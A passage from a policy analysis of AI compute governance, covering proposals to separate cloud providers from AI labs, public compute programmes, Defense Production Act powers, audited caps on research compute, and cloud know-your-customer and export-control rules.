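Separation aims to remove a cloud company's motive to favour its own AI laboratory, so that a regulator does not have to watch for favouritism. The AI Now Institute lists several versions, such as barring cloud companies from the market for foundation models, making the big technology companies divest their cloud businesses, or stopping chip designers from investing in AI developers. The last would apply to Nvidia, which has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

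Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat whose Seattle district includes Amazon's headquarters, has proposed the broadest American version, though it is not yet a bill. Her National AI Charter framework, published on 1 October in *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), would require every AI company to hold a federal charter and shut down those that did not comply.

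Rep. Pramila Jayapal has proposed federal charters under which a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The proposal would also ban shareholdings between companies, interlocking boards and exclusive bundling deals. Chartered companies could not take part in search or social media, or own businesses in sectors such as retail and banking. Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller ones and supervise all of them. Charters would need renewal every ten years.

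At a conference on 1 December, an interviewer asked Jayapal whether Amazon Web Services would have to divest either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems, and she said it would. *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026) reported her answer three days later. The title refers to the separation of commercial from investment banking that Congress ordered after the crash of 1929.

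Jayapal argues in The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026) that separation would reduce the largest companies' dominance and let alternative models emerge. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when its staff studied the partnerships, has endorsed the framework. But the framework does not define "AI company", and the published accounts give no rule for sharing scarce chips. Without one, an independent cloud provider could still serve its largest customer first. Requiring approval by Congress is also poorly suited to helping new competitors, because a promising startup can reach a $1 billion valuation early and would then need the support of a majority of legislators to stay in business.

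Jayapal introduced an earlier separation bill, the Ending Platform Monopolies Act, in 2021. The House Judiciary Committee approved it, but Congress never passed it. Even with her party in control of both chambers, a separation law would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

Senator Bernie Sanders proposes a different separation in his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would have the FTC make companies with more than $200 million in annual AI receipts separate their AI business from everything else within 90 days. Because the bill counts data centres, computing hardware and large models as AI business, one company could still own all three. Google would have to split its AI operations from its advertising, but the new company could keep both the chips and Gemini, which would not help a rival laboratory that needs Google's chips. The separation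 also prepares for the bill's main purpose, putting half the shares of each AI company in a public fund. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gives the bill virtually no chance of passing.

### A separation rule applied to Google and Anthropic

Suppose Congress barred companies that own AI data centres from owning frontier models or holding shares in companies that do, and vice versa. Suppose also that Google chose to keep its data centres.

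| | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Sells Gemini and the laboratory that builds it | Keeps Claude |
| Data centres and chips | Keeps them | Gives up the sites it has begun to lease, if a long lease counts as ownership |
| Shareholdings | Sells its stake in Anthropic | Sells nothing, but its cloud investors must sell their stakes |
| Supply of compute | Signs a contract with Gemini's new owner for capacity it now assigns internally | Keeps its supply contracts, without any rights tied to the suppliers' shares |
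| Sales to customers | May resell other companies' models on its cloud | May go on selling Claude through the clouds |

The rule would be difficult for Google because its search and advertising also run on AI models. If the rule covered those models, Google would have to rent them from somebody else or give up its data centres. If it exempted them, Google would keep a large AI research staff and could probably build another frontier model within a few years. Congress would need a definition that separates a search engine's model from a frontier model, and the two are becoming harder to tell apart.

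Anthropic would have much less to sell, but the rule could block its attempt to become more independent by leasing its own data centres. After a separation, its suppliers would no longer compete with it, so it would have less reason to lease. They could still raise their prices, though, and Anthropic would be unable to supply itself. The owners of the businesses sold would receive the sale price, and a later section covers whether the Constitution requires anything more.

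### Whether integration pays for the data centres

Opponents of separation reply that integrated companies build more capacity. A data centre costs billions of dollars before it earns anything, and a company with its own laboratory and a search engine can use whatever it fails to rent out, which lowers the risk of building. Investments by cloud companies also gave Anthropic and OpenAI much of the money they used to order compute. Compelled access may discourage investment too, as the Supreme Court recognised in *Trinko*. A company that has to share its next data centre with rivals may build a smaller one.

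This argument has some merit, but companies can also finance data centres without integration. Oracle, one of the largest owners of AI compute, has no frontier laboratory. Lenders can also count Anthropic's minimum commitments to its cloud suppliers as future income for those suppliers. But a loss-making laboratory's promise is worth less to a lender than Google's cash, so separation would probably make borrowing more expensive and slow some projects. The 90-day deadline in the Sanders bill would also force a hurried sale at low prices. A later section uses evidence from the break-up of the Bell telephone system to consider how large these effects might be.

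Sharma thinks the present arrangement is a financial danger. A cloud company invests in a laboratory, which spends the money on the investor's cloud, and the investor books it as revenue. When the laboratory's valuation rises, the investor also records a profit on its shares. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. If a laboratory failed, its cloud supplier would lose both a major customer and the value of its shares in the laboratory. Selling the shares beforehand would reduce the investment loss, but a supplier that had built data centres for that laboratory would still have nobody to pay for them.

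### Public compute

A government could build or rent its own computing capacity and leave private owners alone. This would avoid disputes over regulated prices and forced sales, but existing programmes are tiny compared with the companies' data centres.

The main American programme is the National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation has run as a pilot since January 2024. It gives researchers access to federal supercomputers and to equipment and cloud credits that companies donate. A federal task force recommended $2.6 billion over six years for a full version, about a quarter of what Anthropic alone spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. California's CalCompute is less advanced. A state law of September 2025 set up a process to design a public computing cluster, with a report due by 1 January 2027, but the process depends on the legislature funding it.

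The European Union has larger plans. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five AI "gigafactories", to be built with private partners, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Together, five gigafactories would have about 500,000 chips, roughly the number of H100-equivalents that Amazon's Indiana campus held for Anthropic at the end of 2025, although chips newer than the H100 are considerably faster.

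Even one of these sites could train a model with about as much compute as today's leading models used, roughly 10^27 FLOP. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and developers usually achieve perhaps 40% of that. A site with 100,000 H100s would therefore finish the run in roughly ten months, or in four to five months with chips twice as fast. But nobody else could use the site during the run, so its operator would have to choose between supporting one competitor to OpenAI and serving hundreds of university groups and startups.

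Public ownership does not end dependence on the large companies. Sitaraman and Karun Parek studied government-led programmes in nine countries and found four common approaches, according to Vanderbilt University's *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. Sitaraman's *Public Options* lists dependence on corporations and the state's capacity among the trade-offs. A government that rents computing power from Amazon or buys chips from Nvidia has to wait like any other customer, unless it uses its legal powers to get priority.

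## The case for the state directing compute itself

Such powers already exist in the United States. The Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law, lets the president put defence contracts ahead of a company's other work and allocate scarce supplies. Some people would use such a power to concentrate compute in one laboratory so that the United States wins a technological contest with China. Others would use it to slow the contest by limiting how much compute any laboratory may use to make its models more capable.

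### Winning a contest or slowing it

*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. The paper is about building more capacity, but if it is right about the stakes, it also matters who uses the capacity that already exists.

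In the United States, several frontier developers split the available compute and use it to run similar experiments and train similar models. Pooling their chips would speed up the largest jobs. The ten-month training run on 100,000 H100 chips described earlier would take about two months on 500,000, if the chips could work together without losing much efficiency. The developers are unlikely to pool their chips voluntarily, since each hopes to beat the others, and antitrust law would probably stop the leaders from merging. Pooling could also improve safety, because a government can guard a few sites against theft more easily than dozens, and a developer with a long lead has time to test a model for months before using it.

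Officials would have to choose the right laboratory, though. No government would have given the country's chips to Anthropic when former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021.

The argument for slowing down starts from the same rivalry. A laboratory that cuts back its research alone loses ground, even if all its competitors would also prefer to go slower, so a limit has to bind all of them. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds significant downsides in taxes on AI output, bans on new data centres and six-month pauses in training. It recommends capping the total compute a company can use for its own research and development, along with further restrictions. Customers could keep using existing models, but the search for better algorithms would slow down because it requires many experiments.

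AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options and proposes starting with the simplest, a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. A government could enforce the pause by making companies use all their compute for inference, or running models they have already trained. The other three options are harder to carry out, but the project thinks they would work better if governments did them well.

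### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Act contains four powers that matter for compute.

| Power | What it does | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Priority rating (section 101) | Makes a company accept a rated order and fill it before unrated ones | The president considers the order necessary or appropriate to promote national defence |
| Allocation order (section 101) | Makes a company reserve capacity, take or stop a particular action, or keep a use below a maximum | The same, with two more findings if the order controls general civilian distribution of a material |
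| Information demand (section 705) | Makes a company answer questions, keep records and open its books | The government has defined its purpose and has no adequate data already |
| Voluntary agreement (section 708) | Gives companies that cooperate a defence against antitrust suits | The president finds a possible direct threat to national defence, and the Attorney General finds no less anticompetitive way to meet it |

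To control the general civilian distribution of a material, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. The president must also find that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship.

Congress has widened the Defense Production Act's definition of "national defence" over the years, and it now includes energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure (Congressional Research Service, *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*). The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* lists recent uses of the Act for the pandemic, clean energy and mining. In *The Defense Production Act*, a critique for the Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) says that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool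 of economic intervention. That seems right, so a president could probably describe advanced AI as a defence need without stretching the Act much further than earlier presidents did.

The Defense Production Act's voluntary agreements are less well known. In a memo of 11 June 2026, Trump found that conditions in the munitions industry "may pose a direct threat to the national defense", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump Invokes Cold War-Era Law to Boost Munitions Production*. He authorised Defense Secretary Hegseth to seek agreements with manufacturers. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge of industrial policy, wants companies across the industry to work together on supply problems, CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing as Iran war* reports. AI laboratories could conceivably use the same section of the act to coordinate on security,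 or even on a slowdown, without waiting for the antitrust safe harbour they have asked Congress to create. They would need a finding from the president, and the Justice Department and the FTC would supervise them.

Most of the Defense Production Act expires on 11 December 2026. Congress extended the deadline from 30 September through section 2004 of a stopgap spending law (Congressional Record, 2026). The White House budget office is preparing for another stopgap, lasting until 31 March, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), but the Act would still lapse unless Congress included another extension. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least two earlier lapses in the past 40 years, the latest in October and November 2025. A lapse would suspend priority ratings, allocation orders and information demands. The section on voluntary agreements is among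 those with no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the Defense Production Act by five years. It would also stop a president from controlling the general civilian distribution of a material for more than a year (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The president could extend that limit by up to 180 days by personally reporting to Congress that national defence required it. The bill does not appear to have passed by early December.

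### An order reserving a data centre

Suppose that a cloud provider has a campus of 500,000 chips and rents 300,000 to Laboratory A and 200,000 to Laboratory B. The government wants A to have the whole campus for a military model. It could proceed as follows:

1. The Defense Secretary determines in writing that the project is necessary or appropriate to promote national defence.
2. The Pentagon gives A a priority-rated contract. A has to put the same rating on its own order for compute, and the provider must then serve that order before B's.
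3. If this does not free enough chips, the Commerce Department issues an allocation order. It can reserve the campus for rated orders, or tell the provider to stop serving B.
4. The provider moves B's work off the campus. B will struggle to collect damages from the provider, because section 707 of the Act protects companies from liability for obeying such orders.

B's best argument would be about quantity, because a priority rating covers only what A needs to fill the government's contract. If the military project needs 350,000 chips, A gets 50,000 more and B keeps 150,000. A could not use the rating to train its next commercial model. But the same general-purpose model may write software for a bank and plan logistics for the army. Officials could then say that defence needs the most capable model possible, and the number of chips A could claim would have no obvious limit.

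B could also rely on Commerce's own regulations. They permit allocation orders only where priority ratings would not meet the need or would cause severe and prolonged disruption. They also require Commerce to spread the burden equitably among suppliers, without making anyone give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. An order that removed all other customers from one provider's campus would be hard to reconcile with that rule. Commerce can rewrite its regulations, but it has to follow them until it does.

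Lawyers would also argue about whether the president needs the two extra findings, because these apply to a "material" and rented computing time looks more like a service. B could answer that chips are materials and that the Act's definition of materials includes services ancillary to their use. The government's better reply is that one campus, even a very large one, is not the general civilian market. That argument would be much harder to make for an order covering every large data centre in the country.

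Under the regulations, a company can normally refuse a rated order for something it produces only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. Meta might therefore be able to refuse an order for compute it keeps for itself, although Commerce can override the refusal.

The government could not take the campus under the Act. The original law allowed presidents to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense recounts. The provider would keep its buildings and chips and be paid for their use. A court might still see so broad an order as an unlawful seizure (discussed in a later section).

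Software is also a practical obstacle, because laboratories write much of it for particular chips. A laboratory that trains on Nvidia hardware could not make full use of a campus of Amazon's Trainium chips until its engineers had adapted the code.

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, takes consolidation much further. In one of its two endings, the president uses the Act to effectively shut down the most advanced projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to the leader, an invented company called OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, which helps it stay ahead of China while it works to make its models safe.

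The scenario shows why someone worried about safety might still want compute concentrated. Its legal basis is doubtful, because a forced sale to a private competitor looks much more like the lapsed requisition power than like an order about whose work comes first. Giving one company 50% of the world's AI compute would also have been hard in 2025. All the main frontier laboratories together probably used less than half of it, so a president would have had to take chips from ordinary businesses too.

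### The Act's record with AI

So far the government has made only modest formal use of the Act against AI developers. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used it to require developers training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP to tell the Commerce Department about the training run, their protection of the weights and the results of safety tests. The order also required owners of very large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power. The threshold was 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100 chips at the 16-bit rate.

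The administration began to apply the duty in January 2024 (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). Companies had to share their test results, but the tests did not yet have to meet a common standard. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before Commerce had finished a rule requiring regular reports. The duty had lasted less than a year and had never allowed officials to stop a training run.

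In February 2026, the Pentagon considered a more forceful use of the Act while pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei said publicly that month that officials had threatened to invoke the Act to make the company remove its safeguards. He pointed out that they were also threatening to label Anthropic a security risk, which is hard to reconcile with calling its model essential to national defence. The administration went ahead and blacklisted the company, but no order under the Act appears to have followed.

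An order would have tested what counts as a product under the Act. The Pentagon could probably have demanded priority for the version of Claude that Anthropic already sold. But the regulations let a company refuse an order for an item it does not supply, and Anthropic could have said that it did not supply a version without those limits. The government would have answered that the limits were contract terms and that the product was the same without them.

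In the latest episode, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 over a personal scandal, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. Free Press Journal's *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board* relays a Washington Post report that Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had discussed using the Act as leverage to bring Huang back. The Act does not let a president appoint executives. Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia to* reports that, according to one of the Post's sources, officials could instead have made Nvidia shift more production to military projects, which would have reduced its profits.

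A Pentagon official denied the report, saying that the conversations "never happened" and that neither Hegseth nor his deputies had proposed this, according to Hindustan Times' *Pentagon denies Hegseth, other officials weighed using Cold War-era law to restore*. It is unclear whether the idea reached the president, and a person familiar with the board's thinking said the board had not seen the talks as a threat. Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Post that the law did not support tying up Nvidia in government contracts and that export controls would have worked better. The report relies on unnamed sources, but if it is accurate, officials considered using a supply law for a purpose unrelated to supply.

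### Reallocating compute to slow development

Dean and Larsen, who both helped write *AI 2027*, have since worked out how to check a limit on research compute. Under their proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (17 November 2026), each company would keep its chips but change what it uses them for. In their example, research that makes models more capable falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and serving customers rises to 51%. A company with the equivalent of a million H100 chips would cut the amount used for this research from 660,000 to 200,000.

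A company would first keep a log of everything it runs, measured in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour). Each entry would record the type of work, who started it, the kind of chip and the time. For research, the log would also include the code and datasets. For customers' use, it would include the model, the amount of text processed, and the text itself unless the company had agreed with the customer not to keep it.

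The company would then sort the entries, using both AI classifiers and human reviewers. Capabilities research covers experiments on algorithms and data, training stronger models, and running existing models to help with either. It also includes work that improves both safety and capabilities, and customer use that the company feeds back into training. In one sample disclosure, the 66% consists of 64% for capabilities research and 2% for customer use of that kind.

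The company would then need to convert its hours to H100-equivalents, which can change the shares considerably. Suppose it spends a million hours on H100s serving customers and 200,000 hours on Google's TPUv7 chips doing research. In unconverted hours, research is 17% of the total. If each TPUv7 hour counts as 2.3 H100 hours, research comes to 460,000 out of 1.46 million, or about 32%. The company would also estimate how much of its compute was idle, including spare machines and new ones not yet in use.

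Finally, the company would publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. The disclosure would explain the method, give an estimated error rate and describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as unrelated to capabilities. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the disclosure in the safety frameworks that California law requires. They want it moved as soon as possible into financial disclosures or regulation, where a false statement would carry real penalties.

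The proposers concede that this basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat. By their own estimate, the error could be about 6% with additional auditing measures, even under heavy pressure to cheat. If that means 6% of total compute, a company that reported 20% might really be using 26%, still far below 66%. However, no regulator has yet tried the method on a frontier developer.

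The hardest part to settle would be how to classify research. Research on supervising AI systems often makes them more useful too, so a strict definition would exclude safety work, while a loose one would allow much of the research the limit is meant to slow. Dean and Larsen admit they have no crisp definition, but they think the exact line matters little so long as permitted work cannot do much to improve capabilities. That test is sensible, but someone would have to apply it to thousands of projects before their results are known.

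A government could try to impose the scheme through the Defense Production Act. It could demand the logs under section 705, and Commerce's regulations already provide for an "allotment", which sets the maximum quantity of a resource that companies may put to a specific use. A 20% cap could take that form, but it fits the purpose of allocation much less well, because Congress designed allocation to get scarce supplies to defence users and a cap on research would not supply anyone. Officials could argue that they were protecting critical infrastructure from AI-driven cyberattacks. A new statute, like the one Amodei has asked Congress for, would be a much sounder basis for a limit that might last for years. The section on the pace of development discusses how much delay such a cap would cause.

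### Public ownership

Senator Sanders's plan to put half the shares of large AI companies into a public fund is another possible route to control. Hajdari's *Public ownership of AI* reports that Sanders's spokesman, Jeremy Slevin, said the 50% stake would give the public decision-making power. OpenAI's Sam Altman told Sanders that he supported a public stake in principle, but not one that large.

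Shares bring control over compute only if they carry votes. Amazon's stake in Anthropic carries none, and when the Trump administration took 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it agreed to take no board seat and to vote with the directors on most matters. With exactly half the votes, the Sanders fund could block decisions, but it would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass its own or to choose directors who would change how the company used its chips. The fund would have similar influence over the owners of compute, since the bill also covers data centres. But directors owe duties to the other shareholders too, and existing supply contracts would still bind the company. Ownership would therefore be a slow way to direct compute and would work poorly in an emergency.

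The government could also own the computing infrastructure. The Trump administration asked Congress for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding to Regular*. That is about a fifth of Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026, and enough to meet many military needs without taking capacity from commercial customers.

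### Favouritism and concentrated power

Critics of state direction worry that officials would give compute to their allies. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) provides some evidence for this worry from the energy industry. In 2025 Congress provided $1 billion for purchases under the Defense Production Act, with no further directions in the law. In October 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, officials appeared with Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman in a very close race, to announce $42 million for a gas pipeline to New York. They appeared with another Republican facing a serious challenger to announce up to $50 million for power lines serving Virginia and West Virginia. Vice President Vance promised help for a Texas refinery while campaigning in the state for the Republican Senate candidate.

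These were subsidies, which the Act treats separately from orders, and the timing does not prove that politics decided who got them. The administration also had a general policy of promoting fossil fuels. But the sums were small compared with the value of what an allocation order could redirect. At $30,000 each, Laboratory B's 200,000 chips are worth $6 billion, and losing a training run might cost it more.

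Supporters can reply that Congress could write better rules. It could require the president to publish his findings, make laboratories compete for reserved capacity, and give the losers a quick hearing in court. The time limit in H.R. 7688 would also help. But a year is long in this industry, and a laboratory that lost its chips for that long would not regain its position when the order ended.

Concentrated power would remain a danger even if officials chose the best laboratory honestly. One company would hold far more computing power than any rival, but only as long as the president allowed it. The president could use that dependence to demand things unrelated to defence, such as help against political opponents. In *AI 2027*, the small committee that oversees OpenBrain becomes increasingly aware of how much power it has.

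Defenders of state direction point out that private compute is already highly concentrated, and that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the present arrangement is harmless. But the main owners compete, and a customer or employee who falls out with one can go to another. Consolidation would remove much of that protection, and the government, which would normally check a dominant company, would be on its side.

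A uniform cap on research compute would avoid some of this trouble, because officials would not have to pick a winner and anybody could compare the published shares. Larger companies would still have more compute for research. Under a 20% cap, a company with two million chips could use 400,000 for capabilities research, while one with 200,000 could use 40,000. Officials could also still favour some companies when deciding which projects counted as capabilities research, so the auditors would need to be independent of both the companies and the White House.

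## The case for using cloud providers as checkpoints

A cap on research compute works only if outsiders can check it, and the method Dean and Larsen propose starts from logs that each company keeps about itself. If a developer rents its machines, its cloud provider also has some of this information. The provider knows how many chips the developer rented, what kind they were and how long it rented them, because it needs these details for billing.

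Some researchers want governments to put duties on cloud providers as well as on developers, similar to the checks that banks already make on customers under money-laundering laws and that airlines make on passengers. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a regulator could learn about all their biggest customers, including some it had never heard of, by dealing with only those few firms. A duty with a high threshold would not affect most customers, who rent far too little compute to train a frontier model.

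*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sets out four roles for cloud providers. Parts of two or three of them have since become law, mostly to keep computing power from Chinese companies rather than to make AI development safer.

| Role | What the provider would do | Law in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protect models and data from theft | General cybersecurity duties in the EU, none specific to frontier models |
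| Record keeping | Keep records of large customers and their use of compute | US rules on records of who owns a foreign data centre's customers |
| Verification | Check who customers are and whether their use matches what they report | The same US rules, which cover ownership but not safety |
| Enforcement | Refuse or cut off customers who break the rules | A US licence requirement for serving Chinese-owned companies on a large scale |

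The government already knows about prominent developers such as Anthropic, so the main benefit of having cloud providers report on them is a second set of figures to compare with the developers' own reports. Heim and colleagues want the duties to cover companies that use their own data centres too, so that Google would not be exempt for lack of an outside customer. But Google would then be reporting on itself, which would make the second set of figures much less useful.

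### How a know-your-customer scheme works

A full scheme has four steps:

1. The provider checks who the customer is and who ultimately owns or controls it. Names and billing addresses are easy to fake, so Heim and colleagues point to the stricter checks that banks make on risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report.
2. It compares the compute the customer rents with a legal threshold.
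3. If the customer is over the threshold, the provider keeps a record that officials can demand later, or reports the customer straight away. It may also ask what the customer is doing and check whether the machines' activity fits the answer.
4. If the government orders it to, or if the customer cannot show that it has given a required notice, the provider refuses the machines or switches them off.

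Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100 chips for 90 days and the reporting threshold is 10^26 FLOP, as in President Biden's 2023 order. At about 10^15 operations a second per chip, the cluster's peak speed is 2 × 10^19 operations a second. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, it could perform at most 1.6 × 10^26 operations, well over the threshold. But at 40% of peak speed, a typical rate for training, the total is only 6.2 × 10^25, and the customer would need to keep the cluster for about 145 days to reach the threshold.

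A provider would therefore flag this customer if it looked only at its bills, but not if it measured how hard the chips had worked. Even the lower figure is only an upper limit for any single model, because the customer may have trained several. In an example from Heim and colleagues, a customer needs about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% of peak speed to reach 10^26 operations. By the arithmetic above, that cluster would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and 38,000 chips would be enough to reach 10^26.

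The provider also has to distinguish training from other work. A large training run keeps thousands of chips steadily busy for weeks and exchanges little data with the internet, while a model serving customers sends and receives data constantly. Software trained on records from an MIT computing cluster could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that results from commercial data centres might be worse, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent company to a regulator.

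Cloud providers normally cannot tell what data a customer trained on or whether it ran a safety test without looking at the customer's code and files. Some newer chips have a sealed area that could let a customer prove one such fact without revealing anything else, but as of 2024 nobody had fully tested this for large training runs.

### The proposed American rules

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers of computing infrastructure, and their foreign resellers, to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report any that trained a model above the 10^26 threshold. The proposal relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers dealings with foreigners, so it did not require providers to report American customers. Commerce could have made a provider cut off a foreign customer with a record of malicious cyber activity, but not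 just because the customer was training a dangerous model.

Trump revoked Biden's order, and Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule as of early December 2026. The identity checks also rested on an order Trump signed in January 2021, so Commerce might still be able to revive them.

The Export Control Reform Act does not explicitly mention remote use, and a bill called the Remote Access Security Act would add it. According to the summary in Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*, remote access includes a foreign person's use, over a network connection, of an item under US jurisdiction. That wording is not limited to chips, so the bill could also strengthen the legal basis for an order like the one against Fable 5. The bill would let BIS write rules but would not itself require providers to check their customers.

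The bill has had little opposition. A House committee approved it 51–0 in April 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *Remote Access Security Act*, and the full House passed it 369–22 on 12 January 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026) reported that all 22 votes against came from Republicans. Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had introduced a Senate version in December 2025. But the House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and does not appear to have moved since. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless the Senate passes it, alone or as part of a larger bill.

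### The November 2026 rule

Without waiting for the Senate, BIS issued an interim final rule, effective 19 November, that largely closes a gap in American export controls. American rules already required a licence to send advanced chips to China, or to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere else, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains. But it was much less clear whether they stopped a Chinese company from renting the same chips in a third country.

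A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or about 20 other restricted countries, or to their foreign subsidiaries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's speed and the precision of its arithmetic. TechCrunch estimates, according to The Vanguard USA, that this equals about 750 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s running for a year would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, roughly a hundredth of what today's leading models took to train, so the rule applies to customers well below the frontier.

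The rule covers data centres that already have their chips. Taking on a new tenant isn't an export, so BIS treats a switch from a permitted to a prohibited use as a new "transfer" of the hardware. An operator in Malaysia that bought its chips lawfully would need a licence before renting 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. Operators that already do so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. BIS will decide applications case by case. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those in online shops, are exempt if the supplier reports them.

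The know-your-customer duty starts with the supplier, which must get information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The supplier must also look beyond the direct customer, because a startup in Singapore that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company counts as providing access for that company.

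WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for all of this, because BIS earlier advised that rented computing power fell outside its rules and pushed for the Remote Access Security Act. The firm also notes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licences would lift. BIS probably has the authority to attach conditions to new chip shipments, which is ordinary export control. Its legal position is weaker when it regulates what a foreign company does with chips the company already owns.

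The rule applies to hardware sent to, or transferred within, foreign countries, so it appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. This gap is large because most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. The abandoned 2024 proposal would at least have required American providers to identify such a customer.

Data-centre operators had some warning. In May 2025 BIS advised that supplying chips to a foreign cloud provider might need a licence if the supplier knew the provider would use them to train a model for a Chinese company's work on weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Before the November rule, a law firm told operators in an advisory published by Mondaq (2026) that merely housing a tenant's servers might no longer protect them from liability. The firm suggested they find out which chips are in their buildings, who owns and uses them, and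 for what. Civil penalties can reach the greater of about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, and the worst cases can bring up to 20 years in prison.

### Refusing to host an open-weight model

A government could also forbid cloud providers to run a particular open-weight model. If the ban worked, most people who lack their own chips could not use the model. Heim and colleagues similarly suggest that providers could refuse to deploy an unlicensed model.

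No American or European rule in force by early December 2026 appears to require a cloud provider to refuse to run a named open-weight model. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission have a model withdrawn, but those powers are aimed at the model's developer. China comes closer with a technical standard of February 2024, under which companies offering generative AI to the public were to build only on foundation models registered with the authorities. That duty falls on the company offering the service, not on its cloud provider.

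No US ban on Chinese open models has followed the reported July discussions. Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, introduced in January 2025, would ban imports of AI technology developed in China. The ban might cover a provider that downloads Chinese weights and sells access to them. The bill does not appear to have left committee.

How well a hosting ban would work depends on what the provider is selling. Many providers run a catalogue of models themselves and charge for use, so they know which models they host and could remove one within hours. But if a customer rents bare machines and loads the weights itself, the provider cannot tell which model is running without looking at the customer's files. Software could search those files for an exact copy of the banned weights, but it would miss a copy that the customer had trained a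 little further.

Cloud providers would find it harder to spot a customer running a model than one training it. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, while a single copy of a large open model can run on a few dozen or fewer. To find everyone running a banned model, providers would have to inspect small customers too, and the scheme would no longer be cheap or leave most customers alone. A ban that only stopped providers from offering the model in their catalogues would be easy to enforce, but it would mainly affect businesses that use the model openly, because a criminal gang could rent a few machines under a false name and run the model on them.

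### Privacy, split work and foreign clouds

The most obvious objection is that customers will not want their cloud provider to monitor them for a government. Heim and colleagues reply that a scheme can rely mostly on billing records and other technical data that providers already collect, and would only need to cover a few large companies. Privacy laws such as the EU's protect individuals more than companies. Heim and colleagues also suggest that American providers report customers from an allied country to that country's government, which would decide what to share with the US government.

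This answer is fair for a scheme with a high threshold, but the American rules have been broader. The 2024 proposal would have applied to all foreign customers, however small. Under the November rule, a data centre in France may have to give information about its customers to the company that sells it chips, which could have its own interests in the cloud business. The rule would be less intrusive if operators could send that information to a regulator or an independent auditor instead.

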